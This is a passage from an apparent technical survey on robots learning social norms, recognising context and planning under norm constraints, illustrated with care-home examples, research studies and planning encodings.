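The first three reports raise α and leave β at 1, because none of them counts against the ban. The cook's report then lowers both bounds, with β becoming 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The visitor's report moves the centre of the interval only from 0.60 to 0.57, whereas the same report from a reliable fifth person would have moved it to 0.48.

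Each report multiplies the width by p1, whatever the person said. The width therefore shows how little evidence the robot has, and the centre shows which way that evidence points. A single probability doesn't separate the two, since it could be 0.5 both before the robot has asked anyone and after a hundred people have split evenly. In the first case the robot should ask, but in the second another answer would hardly help.

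In ordinary probability, a distribution over the possible share of "forbidden" answers would also separate the two cases, but it needs a starting point, called a prior. Dempster–Shafer theory doesn't require a prior, which is hard to choose for the norms of a building the robot has never entered.

A weakness of the update is that later reports count for more. If the cook had spoken first, the interval after four reports would have been [0.49, 0.90] instead of [0.39, 0.80]. Giving later reports more weight helps when norms change over time, but when they don't, it makes the result depend on whom the robot happened to meet last.

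The researchers tested the method on 30 participants' answers about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path, with four actions common to both. For each place, the intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes. A simple average would also have recovered those shares, but the method adds a record of how much evidence there was.

A robot's observations can mislead it about norms when it is unsure where it is. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, simulated two agents moving from a library into a boardroom. In the survey data, 42% of people had said that talking was permitted in the library. The agent that always knew its location ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for this norm, which includes 0.42. The other agent was unsure of its location near the doorway and counted some boardroom observations as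 evidence about the library. Its interval, [0.57, 0.78], was narrower but did not include 0.42.

### Asking people

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried the idea on Pepper, a humanoid robot with a camera and a voice. They drove it through ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each place, Pepper guessed the type of room and then asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether one of its six actions, such as walking, watching or talking loudly, was permitted. It guessed the type of room correctly in eight of the ten places. Asking three questions took about ten seconds.

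Pepper used the intervals differently from the worked example. A single "no" produced [0, 0], which means complete certainty, and a later "yes" widened the interval to [0, 0.5]. After the first answer, the width therefore showed how much the answers disagreed, but not how few Pepper had received. If Pepper chose its questions by interval width, it would keep asking about talking quietly in libraries, where the answers had differed, and would never recheck an answer it had heard only once.

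The results also suggest that a room type such as "library" or "kitchen" may be too broad a context. Pepper learned norms for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and room type. If it used all 30 of its questions, it asked about six combinations twice. Six intervals show conflicting answers, so every repeated question would have received a different answer in the second room.

The study shows that a robot can collect norms by asking short questions, but it gives little evidence of how well this works with ordinary people, because the experimenter typed all the answers, basing them on earlier norm studies. Pepper also never used the norms to decide what to do, which Ayub and Wagner leave to future work.

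### Learning from what people say

People also volunteer norms, as when a nurse says, "You shouldn't go in while she's asleep." In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2021) built a system that turns such sentences into records with a behaviour, an optional context, an evaluation and a prevalence. For "You should not eat in the bathroom", the system records the evaluation as impermissible. For "People rarely talk in elevators", it records a prevalence but no evaluation, because the sentence describes what people do.

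They give several reasons for using belief functions, the lower bounds of Dempster–Shafer theory, instead of ordinary probabilities. It isn't clear where prior probabilities for norms would come from, and a robot should be able to represent having no reliable evidence. Evidence can also be ambiguous. In their example, a child in a restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. This suggests that throwing shells is either obligatory or optional, but doesn't show which. Belief functions can give weight to "obligatory or optional" without dividing it between the two.

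Olson and Forbus combine statements using Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights in every combination of statements, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose one person says "forbidden" and another says "not forbidden", and the robot gives each statement a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.1 uncommitted. The rule discards the contradictory combination, which has a weight of 0.81, and rescales the remaining 0.19 to give 0.47 for each answer and 0.05 for "don't know".

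If the robot trusts all four reliable people in the library at 0.9, Dempster's rule turns a three-to-one vote into an interval of about [0.990, 0.991], where averaging gave [0.39, 0.80]. Dempster's rule treats the speakers as independent witnesses to one fact, so three who agree outweigh one almost completely. Averaging instead estimates how many people hold the norm. Dempster's rule makes sense for deciding whether the library has a posted rule, but it hides a real disagreement if the cook simply has a different view of phone calls.

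A method for combining statements should pass other tests too. Once the robot has judged how far to trust each speaker, the order in which they spoke shouldn't affect the result, and under Dempster's rule it doesn't. Counting the same remark twice should add nothing, but Dempster's rule treats the repeat as new evidence unless the robot tracks what it has already counted. One speaker also shouldn't be able to override everyone else. A speaker with a weight of 1 would, because the rule would discard everything that contradicted that speaker. Olson and Forbus avoid this by capping each statement's weight at 0.9.

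The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that didn't. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But the researchers had written or simplified many of the sentences, had made sure that the test included every wording their rules could detect, and asked about the same norms that the system had just read. The result shows that the parts work together, but not that the system would understand a casual remark from a resident, such as "We don't really do that here." The system also treats a bus driver, a friend and a stranger as equally trustworthy.

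### Inferring norms from behaviour

A robot could learn norms by watching people, without interrupting anyone. But it would have to work out whether someone returns a cafeteria tray because a norm requires it or because they like a tidy table. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people make this distinction by treating norms as constraints shared by everyone in the setting, and desires as individual. An observer who does this can use evidence from several people at once to infer a norm.

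Under Bayes' rule, seeing someone violate a norm and someone else object can raise the probability a robot assigns to that norm. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that a tray-return norm exists, and that people leave their trays 30% of the time if there is a norm and 70% if there isn't. After the robot sees Bailey leave a tray, the probability falls to 0.3. Then Casey asks Bailey to return it. If bystanders object like this 50% of the time when there is a norm and 10% when there isn't, the probability rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or about 0.68. The figures here are invented, but Tan and Ong used the same story.

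Tan and Ong compared models of this kind with the judgements of 200 people in the United States, who read about the tray and about someone dropping litter. As in the models, people's average belief in the norm fell after a violation and rose again after someone objected. In the littering story, a model in which norms affect both desires and actions matched the judgements best, with a correlation of 0.93. The tray story was less clear, since a model without a norm did as well as the full model, at 0.94. Many participants were certain of the norm before they saw anyone act, and Tan and Ong suggest repeating the test in an unfamiliar setting.

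The experiment examined how people infer norms and involved no robots. Its probabilities came from asking other participants, but a robot would need another source for them. The robot would also have to recognise an objection, which may be only a look.

### Mining operation logs

In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) learn from unlabelled logs of past operation. They assume that all the logged behaviour is acceptable, so the logs contain no examples of what to avoid. They create such examples by altering the logs, for instance by making the robot go faster or crowd the people in front of it. Each alteration shows which direction is worse, but not where behaviour becomes unacceptable.

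A language model then proposes formulas in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance. Each formula gets a score, which in simplified form is:

```
score = margin on the original logs
        − penalty for accepting altered logs
        − penalty for complexity
```

The margin is how far inside the formula's limits a recording stays. The search repeatedly changes formulas to raise the score and produces a single constraint on all the robot's movements.

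The method used logs of people steering robots along pavements to derive 17 conditions that must always hold. One requires a clearance of at least about 0.48 metres. Another requires 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby, so the robot may pass more closely in a crowd. Nobody wrote this dependence on context into the data, although the researchers included an alteration related to crowd density.

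The researchers used the constraint to block a simulated robot's unsafe moves. Over 1,839 episodes with one navigation program, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5%, while the success rate barely changed, from 58.7% to 57.6%. The gain in safety was useful, but the constraint was a rough guide to acceptable behaviour. It rejected about 22% of the logs used to learn it, which were assumed to be acceptable, and flagged only 52% of 1,696 recorded contacts with people in the simulator. On the physical robot, an ordinary distance monitor triggered the replanning, so those runs did not test the learned constraint.

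A person still has to specify which kinds of misbehaviour the method looks for. When the researchers left out the alterations about crowd density, the method kept only 4% of the detection they had added. The method also needs a measurement of whatever the norm concerns. From logs of speeds and distances, it could learn how closely to pass a resident's wheelchair, but not that naming her medicine in front of a visitor is forbidden.

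### Learning what people do instead of what they demand

Suppose busy staff in the care home often knock and walk straight in. A robot trained on their behaviour will learn not to wait for an answer, even if the residents resent the habit and the manager tells people off for it. A norm depends on what people demand of each other as well as what they do, so Malle and colleagues call learning from observation alone misleading.

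Several of the methods above are open to this mistake. *EvoPlan* treats whatever the operators did as acceptable, and the pedestrians they passed had no say in the 0.48-metre figure. Sarathy and colleagues count an observed action as the person's endorsement of a norm. In their library example, someone is eating beside a sign that forbids food, which would count as evidence that eating is permitted. Their test avoided the problem only because it used people's answers about what is allowed.

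Olson and Forbus respond by recording an action's evaluation (whether one should do it) separately from its prevalence (how often people do it). Their system can learn both that people sometimes steal and that one should not steal, without either belief weakening the other. The robot can therefore retain a norm that people often break, as long as it has some evidence about the evaluation. It cannot get that evidence from observations that record only how often each action occurs.

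Objections can help a robot learn a norm, as the tray story shows, but they are least common where a norm is strongest. If everyone in the home keeps medical details private, the robot will never see a violation or hear anyone complain about one. Silence after a violation is also hard to interpret, since residents may not want to criticise staff they depend on.

A robot can also ask people about their norms, though they may recite the official policy instead of the norm they actually hold each other to. It seems sensible for the robot to use observation to find questions to ask and to estimate quantities, and to rely on people's statements for whether something is forbidden or required. If it sees half the staff enter without waiting, it has good reason to ask the residents about it, but not yet to copy the staff.

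### Whose norms?

The residents and the staff may give different answers. In the survey behind the library example, 42% of people thought talking was permitted, and a household can be just as divided about whether the robot may enter a bedroom to collect laundry. The averaging method would show the division but not determine what the robot should do. Dempster's rule can turn a modest majority into near certainty, but when the sides are evenly matched, it leaves neither answer well supported. In an example by Olson and Forbus, five sources disagree about eating on a bus, and "optional" and "impermissible" each end up with a belief of just under 0.5. Their system accepts a norm only at 0.9, so it would accept neither, and the robot would use its default for actions that no norm covers.

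The weights that describe reliability also determine how much each person's opinion counts. If four members of staff and one resident have equal weight, the staff can outvote her about her own door. Giving her more weight would help with the door but would be a mistake in deciding where to store the morphine. A better arrangement would record who holds each norm and who has authority over the matter, so that the resident decides about her room and the nurse about the medicine. None of the studies above tried this, but the definition by Malle and colleagues allows it, because it ties every norm to a particular community and a care home contains several.

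People can agree on a bad norm. If a resident's relatives all tell the robot that she must not phone her friends, a method that learns faithfully will learn that norm. Olson and Forbus tested whether their system's beliefs matched what it had been told, and explicitly did not test whether those beliefs were desirable. Whoever installs the robot therefore has to decide which norms the household can teach it and which ones, such as a resident's right to call for help, nobody in the house can change.

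## Recognising the context the robot is in

A correct norm still fails if the robot misjudges the context, for example by mistaking a resident's daughter for a nurse. The robot can learn about its context only from its sensors, from what people tell it or from its own records.

### From laser scan to room label

Jackson and colleagues used a robot that gets its context from a LiDAR sensor, which sends out laser light in every direction and measures distances from the reflections. These measurements form a point cloud, a set of 3D points marking the surfaces around the robot. LiDAR works in the dark, and its all-round view is harder for a passer-by to block than a camera's.

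To turn the point cloud into a label such as "corridor", the robot uses a method from Siva, Nahman and Zhang, in *Voxel-Based Representation Learning for Place Recognition Based on 3D Point Clouds*. It has four steps:

1. Divide the space around the robot into boxes, called voxels.
2. Compute five features of each voxel. One describes how the points inside it are spread, and three describe the edges in flat pictures of the points, taken from above and from two sides. For the fifth, the program cuts the voxel into eight parts and notes which of them contain any points.
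3. Apply weights learned in training, which are high for the voxels and features that help most and close to zero for those that help little.
4. Compare the result with stored scans of known places, and use the label of the scan that matches.

The comparison uses this formula:

```
score = Σi Σj  wM(i) · wV(j) · |x_ij − y_ij|
```

Here x_ij is feature i of voxel j in the new scan, y_ij is the same feature in a stored scan, and wM and wV are the weights of the feature and the voxel. Voxels near the sensor usually receive the highest weights, so moving a chair at the far end of the lab hardly changes the score, but people crowding round the robot could change it a lot. As printed, the formula adds up differences, so two identical scans score zero, yet in the paper a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Presumably either the formula or the matching rule contains a mistake, and a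 working version would accept a stored scan when the difference is small.

Siva and colleagues tested the method on outdoor scans. It matched clear-weather scans of a simulated city with scans of the same places in snow and fog, and June scans of a university campus with December ones. It did better than versions of itself that lacked one or both kinds of weight, but the researchers didn't compare it with anyone else's method. The weights also varied with the surroundings. The top layer of voxels received about 21% of the weight in the city, which had tall buildings, and 11% on the open campus.

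According to *LifelongPR* (2025), learned methods for recognising places from point clouds tend to fit public datasets too closely and transfer poorly to new scenes and sensors, so a care home would need its own training scans. *Place Recognition Meet Multiple Modalitie* (2025), a review, describes one safeguard, checking each match by comparing the geometry of the two scans. Jackson and colleagues give no error rate for their four room labels, so their trial shows that a label can reach the planner but not how often it is correct.

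The method recognises places it has scanned before, so it can identify the washroom on the second floor but not washrooms in general. The Pepper robot of Ayub and Wagner instead learned types of room from camera images, which is harder because two bathrooms can look very different. Pepper could also report that it didn't know a room's type and ask a person to name it. It correctly reported this for four of the five rooms of a new type. Mistaking a new type of room for a familiar one is worse than asking about a familiar room, which only takes a few seconds, because the robot then applies the wrong norms.

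Once the robot has a label for its context, the goal manager, which takes up goals and selects actions, passes the label to the planner as a fact such as "in(corridor)". The fact can go out of date while a plan runs. It also carries no measure of confidence, so the planner cannot distinguish a doubtful match from an excellent one. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) similarly criticises purely logic-based approaches to norms for typically leaving out the uncertainty of real perception.

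### What a room label leaves out

None of the three care-home norms depends on the type of room, so a room label isn't enough to apply any of them. It also doesn't show who owns what, which a robot needs to know before it fetches a cardigan from the lounge.

Lasers and cameras can't detect much of the missing information. A camera can detect a person, but a nurse out of uniform looks like a visitor, so the robot may need the staff rota or the visitors' book. Somebody has to tell the robot who owns the cardigan. The robot can find the promise only in its own records, so its speech component must store the promise and its deadline when it speaks.

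Jackson and colleagues expect more kinds of perception to give a richer context. Their software already stores knowledge about objects and people, but they chose not to send all of it to the planner because most of it is irrelevant to any one goal and some is too uncertain to state as fact.

*For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to N1. A small robot taught Japanese words to 40 adults, one at a time, and made two rude remarks about each learner's pronunciation and handwriting while another person sat two metres away. The robot spoke the remarks aloud to half the learners. For the other half, it looked around for a bystander, then turned its body away from that person and showed the remarks silently on its screen.

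The robot told the two people apart by recording the learner's face and posture before the lesson. It then swept its head about 45 degrees to each side and counted someone else as present after detecting them in three consecutive frames. Requiring three frames reduces false alarms but makes the robot more likely to miss someone. This is the wrong trade-off for N1, because a needless precaution does less harm than a disclosure.

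Learners rated the adaptive robot's awareness of privacy at 5.84 out of 7, against 3.36 for the robot that spoke aloud, and its social competence at 4.85 against 3.53. They also reported less embarrassment on average with the adaptive robot (2.75 against 3.85), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some learners minded the rudeness itself, which the screen did not soften.

The experiment shows that people value this behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how reliably a robot can manage it. The bystander always sat in the same place, and Nilgar and colleagues didn't record the detections or measure whether the bystander could read the screen. The robot detected only that another person was there, whereas N1 requires it to distinguish a visitor from a nurse.

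### Acting on an uncertain context

A robot will often have to act before it is sure of the context. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, propose rules that combine uncertainty about what the robot sees, its context and the rule itself. In their example, a robot gives a weight of 0.95 to a knife having a sharp edge, 1.0 to being in a kitchen, and 0.8 to the rule that sharp-edged things in a kitchen can be used for cutting. It multiplies the three to get a weight of 0.76 for the conclusion that the knife can be used for cutting. The paper doesn't test the proposal.

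The care-home robot could estimate the context of N1 in a similar way. Suppose a resident asks what her tablet is while a curtain hides part of the room. The robot estimates a 0.1 chance that somebody is behind the curtain, and a 0.8 chance that such a person would be a visitor. The chance that a visitor is present is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Suppose also that disclosing the medicine to a visitor has a cost of 100 and that moving somewhere private first has a cost of 5:

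```
expected cost of speaking here:  0.08 × 100 = 8
cost of moving first:            5
```

Moving has the lower expected penalty, so the robot moves, even though it is 92% sure that no visitor is there. It should speak where it is only if the probability p of a visitor satisfies p × 100 < 5, meaning p is below 0.05. A robot that passed only the most likely context to its planner would record "no visitor" and name the tablet without moving.

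Nobody can measure exactly how bad a disclosure is, but the decision depends only on how bad it is relative to moving. At a probability of 0.08, moving is better if a disclosure is more than 12.5 times as bad as moving.

The robot could also look behind the curtain. If looking has a cost of 1 and always reveals a visitor, the robot only has to move, at a further cost of 5, in the 8% of cases where it finds one. The expected cost is 1 + 0.08 × 5 = 1.4, much less than that of moving straight away. If the robot overlooks one visitor in five, the expected cost rises to 1 + 0.08 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) = 2.92, but looking is still the best option. Even with this error rate, the chance of a visitor falls from 8% to about 1.7% when the robot sees nobody, so it can speak.

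With a belief interval, the robot can compare both ends with the threshold. If the interval for a visitor being present is [0.06, 0.30], it is entirely above the threshold of 0.05, so the robot moves. If the interval is [0.01, 0.30], the threshold falls inside it, and the robot should look or ask before it speaks.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) is about agents that are unsure which norms hold. It uses thresholding and sampling to avoid averaging over every possible set of norms. A robot that applied sampling to its context would pick a context at random, weighted by its beliefs, and plan as if that context were the true one. Sampling can encourage an agent to explore, but here the robot would plan 92 times in 100 as if no visitor were present, which is a poor policy when one mistake is twenty times as bad as the other.

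### Norms that should not be traded against cost

This calculation lets convenience outweigh privacy. If the penalty for moving were 10 instead of 5, the threshold would double to 0.10 and the robot would speak at 0.08. Someone could object that a resident's medical privacy should never be traded for a shorter trip down the corridor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes maximising expected utility as the orthodox response to uncertainty, but notes that this approach may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints.

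A designer who wants an absolute ban still has to decide how it applies when the robot is unsure whether a visitor is present. If any chance of a visitor triggers the ban, the robot can never name a medicine, because it can never rule out that someone is listening. If the ban applies only when the robot is certain, it will almost never apply. The designer could instead apply the ban whenever the probability of a visitor exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.05, however inconvenient it is to move.

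Small risks can add up under a fixed limit. Suppose the robot names medicines 30 times in a week, each time with a 4% chance that a visitor is present. Each act is within the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 71%. The designer could limit the total risk for the week, but then the robot might have to refuse a resident's question on Sunday because it had answered too many since Monday.

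In the original example, the robot should move under both the penalty calculation and the fixed limit. The two methods can disagree when finding privacy carries a high penalty. Suppose a bedridden resident urgently needs to know which tablet to take, and the delay in finding privacy would carry a penalty of 60. Under the penalty calculation the robot should speak, because the penalty for speaking is only 8, but under the fixed limit it must stay silent. Speaking seems right if those are the only options, though the robot should first try showing the name on a screen that only the resident can see. It seems sensible to keep fixed limits for the few norms that no convenience should override, and to weigh penalties for the rest.

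### Noticing which facts matter

In the curtain example, the robot already knows that it should look for a visitor. *NormAct* tests whether a planner can work out which facts in a scene matter. It has 550 simulated scenarios, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, borrowing a mop or finding a friend's ball. In each, the planner can reach an ordinary goal while either respecting or violating a norm. The researchers checked that every scenario had an acceptable solution.

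The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, three language models that accept images. Each received a first-person picture, a copy of it with the objects numbered, the goal and a fixed list of actions such as "knock" and "speak to". The scoring covered only the actions, so a planner got no credit for describing a norm and then breaking it.

Some benchmarks supply the rules, but *NormAct* starts without them and adds cues in stages. With no cue, the planner was told only to go to a bin across the road. The category cue added a reminder to follow traffic rules, and the specific cue was an instruction to use the crosswalk. Each row below covers 1,650 trials.

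| Cue | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Category | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

With no cue, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials. In 779 trials, nearly half of the total, they reached it while violating the norm. In the ball task, where the planner had to stay out of someone else's bedroom, compliance rose from 0.7% with no cue to 71.3% with the specific rule. In the road-crossing task, it rose only from 37.3% to 38.7%, so the lack of a stated rule was not the main obstacle.

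The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help. The first was a written description of the relevant facts, such as several people standing in a line near the pickup point. The second was a set of five general norms that a search program retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 entries. The third was a cue generated by a small vision model, which the researchers had trained on 1,100 synthetic images to describe a scene and its norm.

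| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Retrieved general norms | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Cue from the vision model | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the relevant facts to the planner helped almost as much as stating the rule, although those facts were already visible in the picture. Retrieved norms made little difference. The planner could apparently follow many of the norms without being told them but didn't recognise when they applied, so its main difficulty was picking out the relevant facts.

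Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. First, some descriptions contained hints about the norm. The bedroom task's description included an instruction to consider whether the planner should enter, and the dishwashing task's included the facts that the food would dirty the tableware and that a sink was nearby. Second, the researchers didn't check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so the low score may be due more to a poor search than to the limited value of general norms.

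With the description, Gemini 3 Pro reached its goal in 67.5% of scenarios, compared with 77.6% with no cue. Some tasks counted inaction as compliance, so a planner that never touched a friend's drinks was counted as respecting his belongings, even if it never asked for one. The share of trials that met both the norm and the goal is therefore a better measure of useful behaviour.

A robot with written norms has an advantage over these planners because the context of each norm lists the facts to look for. Before naming a medicine, the robot can find every norm that mentions this action and check the facts in each norm's context, starting with whether a visitor is present. For norms that no one has written down and the robot has not learned, it faces the same difficulty as the planners in *NormAct*.

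The percentages may not carry over to a care home. The scenes were synthetic, without the noise of real sensors, and each lasted at most three rounds of planning and acting, so none involved a promise made an hour earlier. The researchers ran each configuration once and warn that their norms are not culturally universal. Newer models have superseded all three planners and might detect more without help.

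## Planning so that an early step does not force a later violation

Even if a robot knows its norms and has recognised its context, it can take a harmless first step that leaves it with no acceptable next step. This can happen in three ways.

- **The goal needs a later action that is forbidden where it must occur.** A resident in the lounge asks the robot to fetch her medicine list and read it to her there, while her neighbour's family is visiting. Fetching the list breaks no norm, but reading it aloud in the lounge would break N1.
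- **An early act changes the context, so that a permitted act becomes forbidden.** A resident's son is waiting outside her door, and the robot has to let him in and tell her what her new tablet is. If it lets him in first, N1 forbids it to name the tablet. If it names the tablet first, it can do both.
- **An early act creates an obligation that the robot can no longer meet.** Promises are the usual example. Whether the robot can keep one depends on what it has already promised and on what it does next.

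Checking only the next step is less risky for prohibitions than for obligations. In the lounge, the check would stop the robot just before it read the list aloud. The trip would have been pointless, but the robot could still comply with N1 by staying silent. If the robot had promised to do something, doing nothing would break the promise. Look-ahead therefore matters most for obligations and for tasks that do harm when half finished, such as taking a resident's lunch away to warm it and then being unable to bring it back.

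*Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presents its system as a first attempt. The system works at the level of single actions. It detects some violations while the robot is acting, consults an ethical reasoner when every action would break a norm, and records what the robot did so that the robot can justify it afterwards.

### A visit due by three o'clock

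The robot must visit resident A by 15:00. At 14:40, resident B asks for a blanket. The robot is 10 minutes from A's room and 12 minutes from B's. The trip between the rooms takes 10 minutes, and the time spent in each room is negligible.

| Order | First arrival | Second arrival | Promise to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | B at 14:52 | A at 15:02 | Broken |
| A, then B | A at 14:50 | B at 15:00 | Kept |

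A one-step check allows the robot to set off for B, because the robot would not break N2 until 15:00. By then it is in the corridor, two minutes from A's door, and no action can get it there in time. With look-ahead, the robot checks both orders at 14:40 and puts A first.

The robot becomes unable to keep its promise well before 15:00. If it drives towards B for t minutes and then turns back, it needs another t minutes to return to its starting point and 10 more to reach A. It has 20 minutes in all, so t + t + 10 must be at most 20, which means t can be at most 5. After 14:45 the robot will be late whether it turns back or goes on.

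Now suppose B asks the robot to come by 14:55, and the robot agrees. If it visits A first, it reaches B at 15:00, and if it visits B first, it reaches A at 15:02, so it will break one of the two promises either way. To avoid the mistake of agreeing, the robot has to plan before it answers, and its planning domain has to list "promise" as an action whose effect is a new obligation. It could then offer B 15:00 instead.

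### Giving the norms to a planner

Jackson and colleagues use a planner that looks ahead by treating norms as constraints on the whole plan. Its planning domain is written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the usual language for such descriptions. A later version, PDDL3, adds conditions on the sequence of states that a plan passes through. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines several of these conditions precisely. The last condition in the table, which includes a time limit, comes from *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017).

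| Constraint | Meaning | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds in every state | The lid is on the hot drink |
| sometime p | p holds in at least one state | The robot is in the laundry |
| sometime-before p q | If p holds in a state, q held in an earlier one | Somebody answered before the robot was inside |
| sometime-after p q | Whenever p holds, q holds then or later | A tray that the robot picks up gets back to the kitchen |
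| always-within t p q | Whenever p holds, q holds within time t | The robot arrives within 20 minutes of promising to |

The example for "sometime-before" resembles N3 but is weaker, because one answer satisfies the constraint for the rest of the plan. A resident's "come in" at nine would also let the robot enter at noon if both visits belonged to the same plan.

Jackson and colleagues use only "always", to which they reduce both prohibitions and obligations with the step-by-step formulas given earlier. Their norm against taking pictures in a washroom is:

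```
(always (or (not (did-takepicture)) (not (in washroom))))
```

The planner then turns the whole problem into one Boolean formula, built from statements that are each either true or false. Every fact and every action gets a separate variable for each step of the plan. For a robot that is told in the washroom to report who is there, a simplified version with three steps looks like this:

```
start:          in-washroom[0], nothing done yet
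preconditions:  picture[k] → did-noise[k]
                report[k]  → did-picture[k]
effects:        picture[k] → did-picture[k+1]
                report[k]  → did-report[k+1]
no other cause: did-report[k+1] → did-report[k] or report[k]
no movement:    in-washroom[k] → in-washroom[k+1]
norm:           not did-picture[k] or not in-washroom[k]
goal:           did-report[3]
```

(The noise and the picture have similar lines, left out here.) A solver searches for values that make every line true. If the robot starts in the lab instead, the solver can make noise[0], picture[1] and report[2] true, and these variables, in order, are the plan. If the robot starts in the washroom, the solver finds no such values, because the goal requires a report and a report requires a picture, but the robot is in the washroom at every step and the norm rules out "did-picture" there.

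When no plan exists, the planner returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of goals, norms and action conditions that cannot all hold together. The core is minimal, so removing any one member would allow the rest to hold. In this case it consists of the goal, the need for a picture, the robot's location and the norm. A robot could use the core to explain a refusal by saying that it would have to take a picture in the washroom. Jackson and colleagues leave the wording of such refusals to future work.

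A minimal core may not contain every obstacle. If the building also banned loud noises in the washroom, either ban would block the goal on its own, and the core might contain only one of them. A person who lifted that ban would then get a second refusal because of the other. Planners of this kind also usually fix the number of steps in advance and try a larger number if they find no plan. A core for three steps shows only that three steps are not enough, so the planner needs some limit at which it stops searching.

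### The trial in four rooms

Jackson and colleagues tried the system in a university building with a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot without arms. In the corridor, the lab, the washroom and the study room, a person told it to "report occupants". To report, the robot had to take a picture, and before that it had to make a noise to get people's attention. Making the noise had no preconditions. The only norm banned taking pictures in the washroom.

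To avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers replayed LiDAR data they had recorded before the trial, and the robot planned its actions without carrying them out. In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the planner returned the three actions in the right order. In the washroom, it returned an unsatisfiable core showing that taking a picture was incompatible with being there.

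This shows that the parts pass the right information to each other and that the planner can find a conflict beyond the next action. A one-step check would presumably have let the robot make its noise in the washroom and stopped it only before the picture. However, the researchers didn't compare their system with any other, so nobody has measured that advantage. The test also covered only one goal and one norm, so getting the expected result in each room is little evidence of how the planner would handle a realistic set of rules.

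The robot could not move within a plan, so no action in the trial could change the context. The trial covered goals that need a forbidden later action, but not promises or acts that change the context, such as letting in the son.

### Two traps in the encoding

Both traps come from facts that leave out where something happened. The first is the persistence of "did-takepicture", noted earlier, which bars the robot from the washroom after a picture in the lab. Regression, a technique that Mantenoglou and colleagues use, shows why. It works out what must be true before an action for a constraint to hold after it. For the washroom norm, it gives:

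```
before take-picture:    not in washroom
before enter-washroom:  not did-takepicture
```

The author of the norm wanted the first condition but also gets the second.

The same trap is worse for N1. Suppose the author forbids any state in which a visitor is present and "did-name-medicine" is true. The robot names a tablet in private at ten o'clock, and a visitor arrives at eleven. If the robot's records still list the fact as true, the next plan begins in a forbidden state. Mantenoglou and colleagues treat a problem whose starting state breaks an "always" constraint as unsolvable, since no later action can undo the violation. The robot therefore could not plan any task, even fetching a glass of water.

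The second problem is that the goal "did-report-occupants" doesn't specify which room's occupants to report. The robot's domain in the trial did not include moving. If it had, the planner could have answered the command in the washroom by having the robot go to the lab, make a noise, take a picture and report. This plan would satisfy both the goal and the norm, but the person would learn who is in the lab instead of who is in the washroom.

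Adding the room to each fact removes both traps from this scenario:

```
goal:  did-report(washroom)
norm:  always not did-picture(washroom)
```

The domain must also require the robot to be in a room to photograph it and to have a picture of that room before reporting on it. A picture of the lab then neither satisfies the goal nor keeps the robot out of the washroom. Adding the room doesn't help with N1, because a visitor can come and go while the room stays the same. For N1, the author can use a fact such as "naming-medicine-now", which is true only during the step in which the robot speaks.

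### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

The planner described so far assumes that every action has one known outcome, but corridors get blocked and lifts are sometimes on the wrong floor. A Markov decision process allows each action to have several possible next states, each with a probability. The robot can then calculate its best chance of still complying with its norms from each state.

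The promise to A can be written with six states. (The probabilities are invented, and the lift is a shortcut that the robot can sometimes catch from B's floor.)

| State | Actions and outcomes | Best chance of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | None | 1 |
| Late | None | 0 |
| Blocked on the way to A | Wait: 0.5 kept, 0.5 late. Detour: 0.8 kept, 0.2 late | 0.8 |
| On the way to A | Drive on: 0.9 kept, 0.1 blocked | 0.98 |
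| In B's room | Corridor: late. Lift: 0.3 kept, 0.7 late | 0.3 |
| Start | A first: on the way to A. B first: in B's room | 0.98 |

The calculation starts from the final states and works backwards. For each action, it multiplies the value of every possible next state by its probability and adds the results. A state's value is the value of its best action. When the robot is blocked, the detour gives 0.8 and waiting gives 0.5, so that state's value is 0.8. On the way to A, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. At the start, going to A first gives 0.98 and going to B first gives 0.3. In a larger model where the robot can return to earlier states, the program repeats the calculation until the values settle.

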